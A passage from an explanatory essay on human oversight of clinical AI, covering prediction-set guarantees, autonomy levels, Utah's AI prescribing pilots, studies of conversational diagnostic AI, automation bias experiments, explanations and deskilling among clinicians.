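A high score means the model assigned the correct diagnosis a low probability. The hospital sorts the scores from smallest to largest and sets the cutoff at the score in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90. If that score is 0.80, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives heart failure 0.55, pneumonia 0.30 and a clot in the lung 0.15, the doctor sees heart failure and pneumonia.

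The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set includes the correct diagnosis. The 90% chance holds even for a poor model, but the sets may then be too long to be useful.

The 90% is an average that can hide failures in a small group. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have common conditions, and their sets include the correct diagnosis 95% of the time. For the 100 patients with rare conditions, the rate is only 45%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the sets miss the correct diagnosis for most patients with rare conditions. A hospital can calculate a separate cutoff for each group, but it needs enough past cases in every group. The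 guarantee also averages over possible choices of the 99 patients, and with so few, the true rate for one hospital's cutoff could easily be 87% or 93%.

The guarantee also does not carry over to the subset of cases that a system answers. Suppose the software answers only when the set contains exactly one diagnosis, which happens for 50 of 100 patients. If all ten misses fall among those 50, the error rate for those answers is 20%.

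The guarantee fails when the mix of patients changes, because the new scores no longer come from the same population as the old ones. A hospital that opens a transplant unit will see infections that were rare among its 99 past patients, and more than 10% of its sets may then miss the diagnosis. The calculation doesn't reveal this, so staff have to keep comparing the sets with confirmed diagnoses.

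### Levels of autonomy

When a system abstains, the case goes to a person, but the hospital must also decide whether the software may act on the other cases. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026) proposes a five-level scale, which the table applies to apixaban.

| Level | Liu's name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software displays the dosing label |
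| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends 2.5 mg for this patient |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the order, and a doctor releases it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It sends the order itself if the patient meets agreed conditions |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It adjusts the treatment over time as new results arrive |

At A2, a clinician must give explicit, informed authorisation for each case before the software can release anything. This requirement ends at the boundary between A2 and A3, which Liu calls the delegation boundary.

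An autonomy level applies to one action in one workflow, so the same product could send routine refills at A3 and only recommend dose changes at A1. Liu wants hospitals to record what each system may do, under what conditions and on what evidence, and to withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when those conditions fail. Liu treats greater autonomy as optional and calls for independent tests of whether people agree on how to classify a system. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts the start of delegated execution at its own level 3, so a level number means little unless the reader knows the scale.

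A system's level of autonomy also does not show how much harm its mistakes could cause. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that autonomy should depend on an action's consequences and whether it can be reversed. On this view, human review matters most before high-consequence or irreversible actions. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* applies a similar principle to kidney care, where software might monitor laboratory values automatically but need a clinician's confirmation for riskier steps.

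### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that moves from A2 to A3 in stages. Nolla Health's software prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor about their acne. Patients verify their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), patients get a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes, with a prescription if appropriate.

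The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists only low-risk topical treatments as permitted, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. Fixed rules block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or whose acne scores above 3.5 on a severity scale. But if the software underestimates severity from the photographs, a patient with severe acne could pass the check.

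| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role | Level on Liu's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out | A2 |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | A3 |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month and every case with a reported side effect | A3 |

Accounts of the stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one approving physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. The table uses the accounts from the state and the company, which both describe two approving physicians and a monthly sample.

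To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The company told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations. In a test on 100 patients, software with a true agreement rate of 92% would still have about an 18% chance of reaching the target by luck. Physicians who see a proposed prescription may also approve one they would not have chosen themselves, a form of automation bias.

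Sampling in the third stage could miss rare errors. Suppose the software issues 500 prescriptions in a month and five are wrong. A random 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. Reports of side effects would reveal some of the others, but a patient whose cream does not work may never report it.

The state keeps several controls of its own. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours and return to full physician review. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires every party to sign any change to the safety protocol. The state can also end any pilot at any time, according to the office's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*.

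An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions, led to a dispute about whether such controls are enough. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the pilot. In its letter, the board argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and drug interactions (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the software must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can request a physician.

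Automatic escalation works only if the software receives the relevant information. If a patient doesn't mention dizziness, the software can't escalate because of it, but a doctor might notice the problem during a visit. Patients therefore lose more protection if their physicians used to reassess them carefully at each refill.

The state has since tightened the Doctronic agreement. Originally, the software could move beyond full review after 250 prescriptions in total, so if 240 had been for blood pressure drugs, another group of medications could have advanced after only ten. Each group now needs 250 prescriptions of its own. The state also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list of permitted drugs.

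The Utah Office of AI Policy's undated status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months of the refill pilot. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but practitioners were still authorising every request, so the results so far provide little evidence about unsupervised prescribing. An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse the software had found possible vulnerabilities, though the state thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm.

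TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion Health's software for psychiatric refills must reach more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and 99% over the next 1,000. These thresholds are higher than Nolla's 95%, but they are hard to compare because a reviewer can only approve or refuse a refill, while a choice between acne treatments leaves more room to disagree. The Utah Department of Commerce also requires the software to hand off patients who show signs of mania or suicidal thoughts.

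### When an AI takes the history and a physician authorises the advice

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests a design that stays at A2. The system, guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), is a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE that interviews patients by text but should not give them a diagnosis or any other advice specific to them.

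One LLM agent interviews the patient. A second checks each reply for individual advice before the patient sees it and can revise it up to three times. A third writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician sees the note and draft alongside the full transcript on one screen, edits them and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. This review can happen hours after the interview, so no physician has to watch the conversation.

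Actors played patients in 60 scenarios and went through each one with g-AMIE, with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and with a primary care physician who had limited experience. All three groups worked under the same restrictions. The supervising physicians did not know whether a person or g-AMIE had taken the history.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
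|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice in the interview | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Ranked the correct diagnosis first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervising physician approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Independent physicians rated the combined result favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The guardrail therefore failed in about one interview in ten, usually by letting through a single piece of advice. The agent that checks the replies is an LLM, so unlike a lookup in a list of valid codes, it is not guaranteed to catch every case.

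The comparison probably understates what clinicians can do, because they normally give advice as they talk to patients and few would have practised withholding it. An AI grader judged the diagnoses in the table, but independent physicians also preferred g-AMIE's.

Supervising g-AMIE took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But independent physicians judged the supervisor's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases, often because the supervisor had not edited the note properly. Edits improved the diagnoses in 6.7% of cases and made them worse in 21.7%.

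In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried a different version of AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. AMIE took each patient's history up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, with a warning to discuss them with their doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

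A supervising physician watched each patient's conversation with AMIE live and could stop it because of a risk of harm, severe distress or a request from the patient. None of the 100 conversations met the criteria for stopping. If the true rate were 3%, a set of 100 conversations would still have no stops about once in 20 times. AMIE may also have made mistakes that didn't meet the criteria, which the physician could correct with the patient afterwards. The clinic excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, so the result does not cover some of the patients for whom a mistake could be most serious.

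AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, according to the patients' charts eight weeks later. Physicians who did not know the source rated its diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', but the doctors' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective. The doctors could read AMIE's list before making their own diagnoses, which may have made their diagnoses more like AMIE's. Brodeur and colleagues showed that this workflow is feasible under close supervision. They did not test whether the clinic could safely do without a physician watching each conversation.

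### Nominal control

A physician who is formally in charge has only nominal control if they lack the time, information or authority to stop a mistake. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing frameworks do not clearly define how much review is still meaningful as systems become more autonomous.

Clinicians can run short of time because software produces cases faster than they can review them. A doctor with an hour to approve 120 prescriptions has 30 seconds for each, which may be enough to compare the dose with the patient's age but not to read the patient's history.

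Missing information is harder to notice, because even a well-written note does not show which questions were never asked. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that its examiners considered important, more than the two groups of clinicians (40.0% and 51.7%), but it still missed over a third. Clinicians can find these gaps by reading the transcript, but that takes some of the time the system is supposed to save.

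A reviewer can also have time and information but no authority to act. In the later stages of the Nolla pilot, every prescription still carries a licensed physician's name, but it goes out before a physician reviews it. The reviewer can change the treatment afterwards but cannot stop the original prescription. A week's delay in correcting a prescription will rarely matter much for an acne cream, but it could for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

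Omeljančiuk and colleagues distinguish meaningful human control from the technical task of overseeing a system's outputs. They call for clinical judgement to take priority, recommendations that clinicians can trace and explain, openness with patients, and clinicians to retain their authority.

Approval and acceptance rates do not show whether reviewers catch mistakes. A hospital could test this by adding prescriptions with known errors to the review queue and blocking them from reaching the pharmacy. If reviewers stop five of 20, they are catching roughly a quarter of such errors. Repeating the test during a busy shift, or with the full transcript on screen, would help the hospital find out whether reviewers catch more errors when they have more time or information.

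## What clinicians do with AI advice in experiments

In many experiments resembling the planted prescriptions, researchers deliberately give clinicians wrong advice and record who follows it. Most use written cases or stored images, so no patient depends on the answer. Participants may therefore take less care than they would at work, or they may take more because they know someone is scoring them. Researchers also usually make wrong advice artificially common so that they can measure its effect, which gives participants more reason to become suspicious of the advice.

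### Wrong advice about images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez's review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

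| Radiologists | Suggestion was right | Suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got over half of those mammograms wrong. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice, so measuring the harm alone would require comparing wrong suggestions with none. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make.

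An AI can also mislead by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from the British health service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader caught 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers may have treated the absence of a prompt as a sign that the image was normal. Ten readers is a small sample, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

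Some of this deference has little to do with AI. In another experiment in the same review, researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases.

A larger experiment tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased model. About half of the clinicians received image-based explanations with the predictions. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the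 table shows how it changed with AI.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians scored 2.3 points higher when they saw explanations than when they didn't (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the true effect could be a moderate benefit or a small harm. Even with explanations, clinicians did much worse with the biased model than on their own.

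### Physicians working with an LLM

Giving physicians a good model does not necessarily improve their diagnoses. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All could use their normal references, such as UpToDate and Google, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in awarded points for the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

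Clinicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8), so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

The researchers had transcripts for 22 of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group, and all 22 had used the tool. Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting may explain the gap, because they had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while the physicians received no training. The scoring may also have favoured the LLM, since it gave points for writing out evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a busy physician might keep short. The trial tested neither explanation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later paper by Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), says more recent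 evidence suggests that the gains may depend on training or on a workflow designed for collaboration.

Training does not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, mid-2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half the physicians unaltered recommendations and gave the other half recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases.

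The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. For the leading diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the two groups scored the same on those cases, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the cases they affected.

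Participants could choose whether to consult the AI, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in both groups did. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether it helped. An untrained group might have lost even more points. The trial also had no group without AI, so it does not show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

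The same team then tested a warning system in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three LLMs of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

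This trial is some of the best evidence that a practical change to the screen can reduce automation bias. It tested the cues together, so it can't show whether the benchmark figure contributed anything. The lights may also work better on planted errors than on errors that LLMs make on their own. Other LLMs can probably detect a mistake that a researcher has put into a sound recommendation, but several LLMs might share a misconception and all rate the wrong answer highly. A physician who had learned to rely on the light would then have less reason to look further.

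### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the format of an LLM's answer affects what doctors do with it. The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers did not remove GPT-4's mistakes.

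| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list), 80% (anywhere on it) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

In the last column, the lower figure in each range is for cases where the diagnosis was wrong but the explanation was correct, and the higher figure is for cases where both were wrong. For the list, the column counts only the first diagnosis.

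Only step-by-step reasoning gave a statistically significant improvement over no AI. It also beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points and the list of five by 9.7. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists decide when to trust the answer. They suggest that a list may look complete, leading doctors to choose from it and stop considering other possibilities.

The formats also differed in how often GPT-4 was right, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. GPT-4's diagnosis was correct in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, but its first choice on the list was correct in only 13. A radiologist who copied the first diagnosis without reading anything else would have scored 80% with step-by-step reasoning and 65% with the list. That 15-point gap is larger than the 9.7-point gap the researchers observed.

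Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage. The advantage disappeared when they compared only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats. Accuracy on these cases seems to have been 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the single diagnosis and 77.6% without AI, although the paper's sentence on these results gives two figures for the single diagnosis.

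The researchers reasonably object that this comparison excludes the cases where AI support made the biggest difference. The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and scores this high suggest that GPT-4 got nearly all of them right, so the comparison could hardly show whether reasoning helps doctors spot mistakes. But for the same reason, the experiment has not established that the format caused the improvement. A cleaner test would give every group the same diagnoses, including the same wrong ones, and change only the explanation.

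The figures for wrong diagnoses have a similar problem. GPT-4 was wrong in four cases with step-by-step reasoning and in seven with the list. The extra cases may have had especially tempting wrong answers. Spitzer and colleagues also counted a radiologist as following the AI whenever the two diagnoses matched, so the count would include mistakes the radiologist would have made without the AI.

### A simulated clinic

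Cusacovich and colleagues measured how often doctors make the same mistakes as an AI when they can't see its output. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with GPT-4o, which played patients from a script. An AI assistant processed every conversation, but only in some consultations did it show the doctor possible diagnoses and questions to ask while the doctor talked. In the rest, its output was hidden.

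After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, the list included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The first diagnosis was right in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, but this difference could have been due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer.

When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of doctors who could see it gave a matching first diagnosis, as did 38.8% of those who could not. Counting every match as deference would therefore greatly exaggerate the assistant's influence. The 17-point difference may reflect overreliance, but it was not statistically significant (P = .09).

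The benefit may be smaller in a real clinic. The researchers chose difficult cases and told the doctors not to use other references, which most doctors normally have. The patient simulator and the assistant both used GPT-4o models, and an LLM may be better at interpreting a patient's answers when a similar LLM generates them. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

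### Doctors and the public

Explanations can affect doctors and patients differently. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs. An AI gave an answer for each photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that it was right on ten and wrong on two. Participants saw the AI's answer with either a confidence score or one of three explanations: a heat map, similar images, or text from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The table shows how each format changed their accuracy compared with no AI.

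| What participants saw | AI was right | AI was wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The LLM explanation gave the best overall result because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong, but it also did the most harm when the AI was wrong. If its effects in both cases stayed the same, people given LLM explanations would be less accurate than they were alone if the AI was right less than about 61% of the time.

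A separate network made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V then wrote an explanation for whatever diagnosis it received. In one case, the network classed a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma. The explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves, a sign of melanoma that an untrained person could easily accept. Participants were also more willing to accept correct answers with poor LLM explanations than with poor heat maps or similar images.

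Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, identifying which of hundreds of skin diseases a photograph showed. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article on the published study, the physicians did best with the AI's prediction alone, gained least from LLM explanations and were not misled when the AI was wrong.

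The physicians' resilience to wrong suggestions is weaker evidence than it seems. Their accuracy was only 11.5%, so it had little room to fall, and a wrong suggestion may have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. The two groups also did different tasks, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, so training may not fully explain the difference between them.

In both groups, people did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its answer before forming their own opinion. Asking users to commit to a diagnosis first might therefore reduce overreliance, but it could also reduce the benefit of good advice. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) is a review of 45 studies, one of which compared the two orders. Clinicians in that study performed better overall when they saw the AI's advice first.

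### What raises trust and what improves decisions

Clinicians often say that explanations make them trust a system more. In the Atlanta survey by Darla and colleagues, 79% of the 57 clinicians agreed that understanding an AI's output increases trust, and the same percentage worried about overreliance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, found that explanations had a positive effect on trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies measured safety, and the effect was positive in two, negative in two, and mixed or absent in the other two.

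Clinicians may value other things more than explanations, though. *Towards HCXAI* (Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez) surveyed 41 health professionals and interviewed six. The participants ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in their trust, though they still wanted explanations to support their own judgement. The sample came mainly from Navarra, Spain, and Cadena-Yanez and colleagues note that people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output.

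People can also misjudge how much an explanation helps them. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study found the three formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy varied with the format.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of telling people how reliable an AI is. The 272 participants were members of the public, who judged from personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases. One group of participants saw how accurate the AI had been for similar people. To calculate this, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict the AI's mistakes, used its branches to sort people into groups, and measured the AI's accuracy in each.

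| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. They also scored slightly higher than the AI itself, which is possible only if people reject some of its mistakes. Overall accuracy doesn't help people spot those mistakes because it is the same for every case. With a figure for similar cases, users can see which predictions need a closer look, even without an explanation of how the AI made them. These two groups reported no better understanding of the AI than the other groups.

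The confidence and accuracy figures helped only when they were informative. The researchers had chosen the AI's eight mistakes so that four came with a low figure and four with a misleadingly high one. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, participants who also saw a figure followed the AI less often when the figure was low and more often when it was high.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) uses these results to recommend that clinical systems show doctors how well the AI performed on similar past cases. The recommendation is sensible, but the original results do not support the abstract's claim that this information was especially valuable when the AI was confidently wrong. Participants who saw how well the AI performed on similar people followed its confident mistakes more often than those who saw only its prediction. They followed them slightly less often than participants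 who saw the AI's confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Clinicians might also use the figures differently from the participants, who found out after every decision whether they had been right and so had a chance to learn how far to trust the AI. A doctor may wait weeks for a confirmed diagnosis or never receive one. A hospital may also have few similar cases from which to estimate the AI's accuracy. If an AI was right in 13 of 20 past cases, the screen would show 65%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 85%.

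### Why the findings on explanations differ

Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. Differences between studies in how often the AI was right could produce these mixed results even if every explanation affected clinicians in the same way.

Suppose an explanation makes doctors more willing to accept any advice, so that they accept 90% of right advice instead of 80%, and 50% of wrong advice instead of 30%. For simplicity, suppose also that rejecting right advice always leads doctors to get the case wrong, and rejecting wrong advice always leads them to get it right.

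| AI is right in | Correct diagnoses without the explanation | Correct diagnoses with it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 cases | 72 + 7 = 79 | 81 + 5 = 86 |
| 50 of 100 cases | 40 + 35 = 75 | 45 + 25 = 70 |

If an explanation made doctors follow AI advice more often, whether or not the advice was right, it would improve their decisions in an experiment with a good AI and worsen them in one with many planted errors. Neither result would show that the explanation helps doctors tell right advice from wrong. To show that, a study would have to report results separately for right and wrong advice, and only 13 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed did so.

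Explanations can also have different effects depending on whether the advice is right or wrong. In two of the reviewed studies, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust, presumably because they noticed a flaw. In three others, explanations made performance worse when the AI was wrong. The published version of the review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, concludes that individual clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

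One possible reason is that some advice takes more effort to check. Sánchez points out that a doctor can quickly inspect a region that software has flagged in an image, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. This would fit the weak results for LLM assistance in Goh and colleagues' trial, but Sánchez presents it as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. If it is right, explanations should also be more useful to people who already know the subject. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, experts benefited from explanations when the AI was uncertain, but non-experts did not.

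Explanations also vary widely in kind. Jackson and colleagues found that explanations of a particular decision worked better than general information about the model. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations combining text with marked regions of the image increased dermatologists' trust and their confidence in their diagnoses. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), an eye-tracking study, reports an improvement in accuracy as well. A heat map that does not faithfully describe the model is much less useful to a doctor, however carefully the doctor examines it.

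Studies also use different baselines. Spitzer and colleagues' 12.2-point difference is between step-by-step reasoning and no AI, so it includes the benefit of the diagnosis itself. The 2.3-point difference in the experiment on respiratory failure is between a biased model with explanations and one without. The two figures therefore don't show that written reasoning works five times as well as image-based explanations.

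### Loss of skill

All these experiments measure what clinicians do while the AI is available. Regular use could also make them worse at working without it, which researchers call deskilling. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, Budzyń and colleagues' study of colonoscopy in four Polish centres.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious areas on the video as the doctor works, and in one randomised trial it raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it.

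| Period | Colonoscopies without AI | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After the centres introduced AI | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Doctors who had grown used to the prompts may have searched less carefully without them.

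The study was not randomised, so other explanations are possible. Once the software was available, the patients who had a colonoscopy without it may have differed from earlier patients in ways the adjustment missed. Detection may also have been falling for unrelated reasons, and a comparison group of centres that never introduced AI would have helped to test this. Three months is too short to tell whether the effect lasts or whether doctors recover when they stop using the software. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal and found no comparable evidence from other specialties.

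The possibility still matters for human control, because a doctor expected to catch the software's mistakes must be able to find what it missed. Sánchez proposes that hospitals evaluate regular audits of how well clinicians perform without AI. An endoscopy unit could switch the software off for a random sample of patients and track each doctor's detection rate, but those patients would lose the benefit of any extra adenomas the software would have found. Test sets of recorded procedures would avoid this, but they would measure only whether a doctor recognises an adenoma on screen, not how thoroughly the doctor searches the bowel.

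## Whether trust requires all three properties

Doctors gain little from the authority to overrule software if they cannot tell when it is wrong, so people who want clinicians to stay in control usually ask for interpretability and grounding as well. But each property has drawbacks, and one can sometimes make up for the lack of another.

### Systems that lack one property

The additive model of pneumonia deaths was readable, and its developers could delete any term, but it lacked grounding because its terms came from hospital records instead of medical knowledge. It predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, and doctors could spot the error because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If the model had made a similar error about a rare condition, they might have had no reason to object and no source to check.

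A citation supports a recommendation only if the source applies to the patient. *Beyond Explainability*, Hackstadt's student essay on medical ethics, describes a case in which Watson for Oncology recommended a chemotherapy drug for a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Doctors use that drug only when the cancer has spread there, but the program cited a study showing that the drug worked. That mistake was obvious, but citing a real study could make a subtler one more convincing.

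Hackstadt's example of an opaque system is an earlier version of the sepsis model sold by Epic, a maker of electronic record software. The model used the patient's own record, and doctors could ignore its alerts. A 2021 investigation found that it performed worse than Epic had claimed and relied partly on signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test. A doctor who could not see this might have taken the alert as independent support for her suspicion.

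A system can also be readable and grounded but impossible for the hospital to change. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical algorithm that rates doubtful cancer scans as more serious when the patient lives near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the ratings stay high. The algorithm is opaque, but making it readable would not be enough to fix it. Suppose the software displayed the factory rule and the study behind it. A doctor who knew about the closure could disregard the rule, but if only the vendor could change it, her colleagues would keep seeing inflated ratings. Some patients would have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them, and this overtreatment is hard to detect afterwards.

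### What one property can do for another

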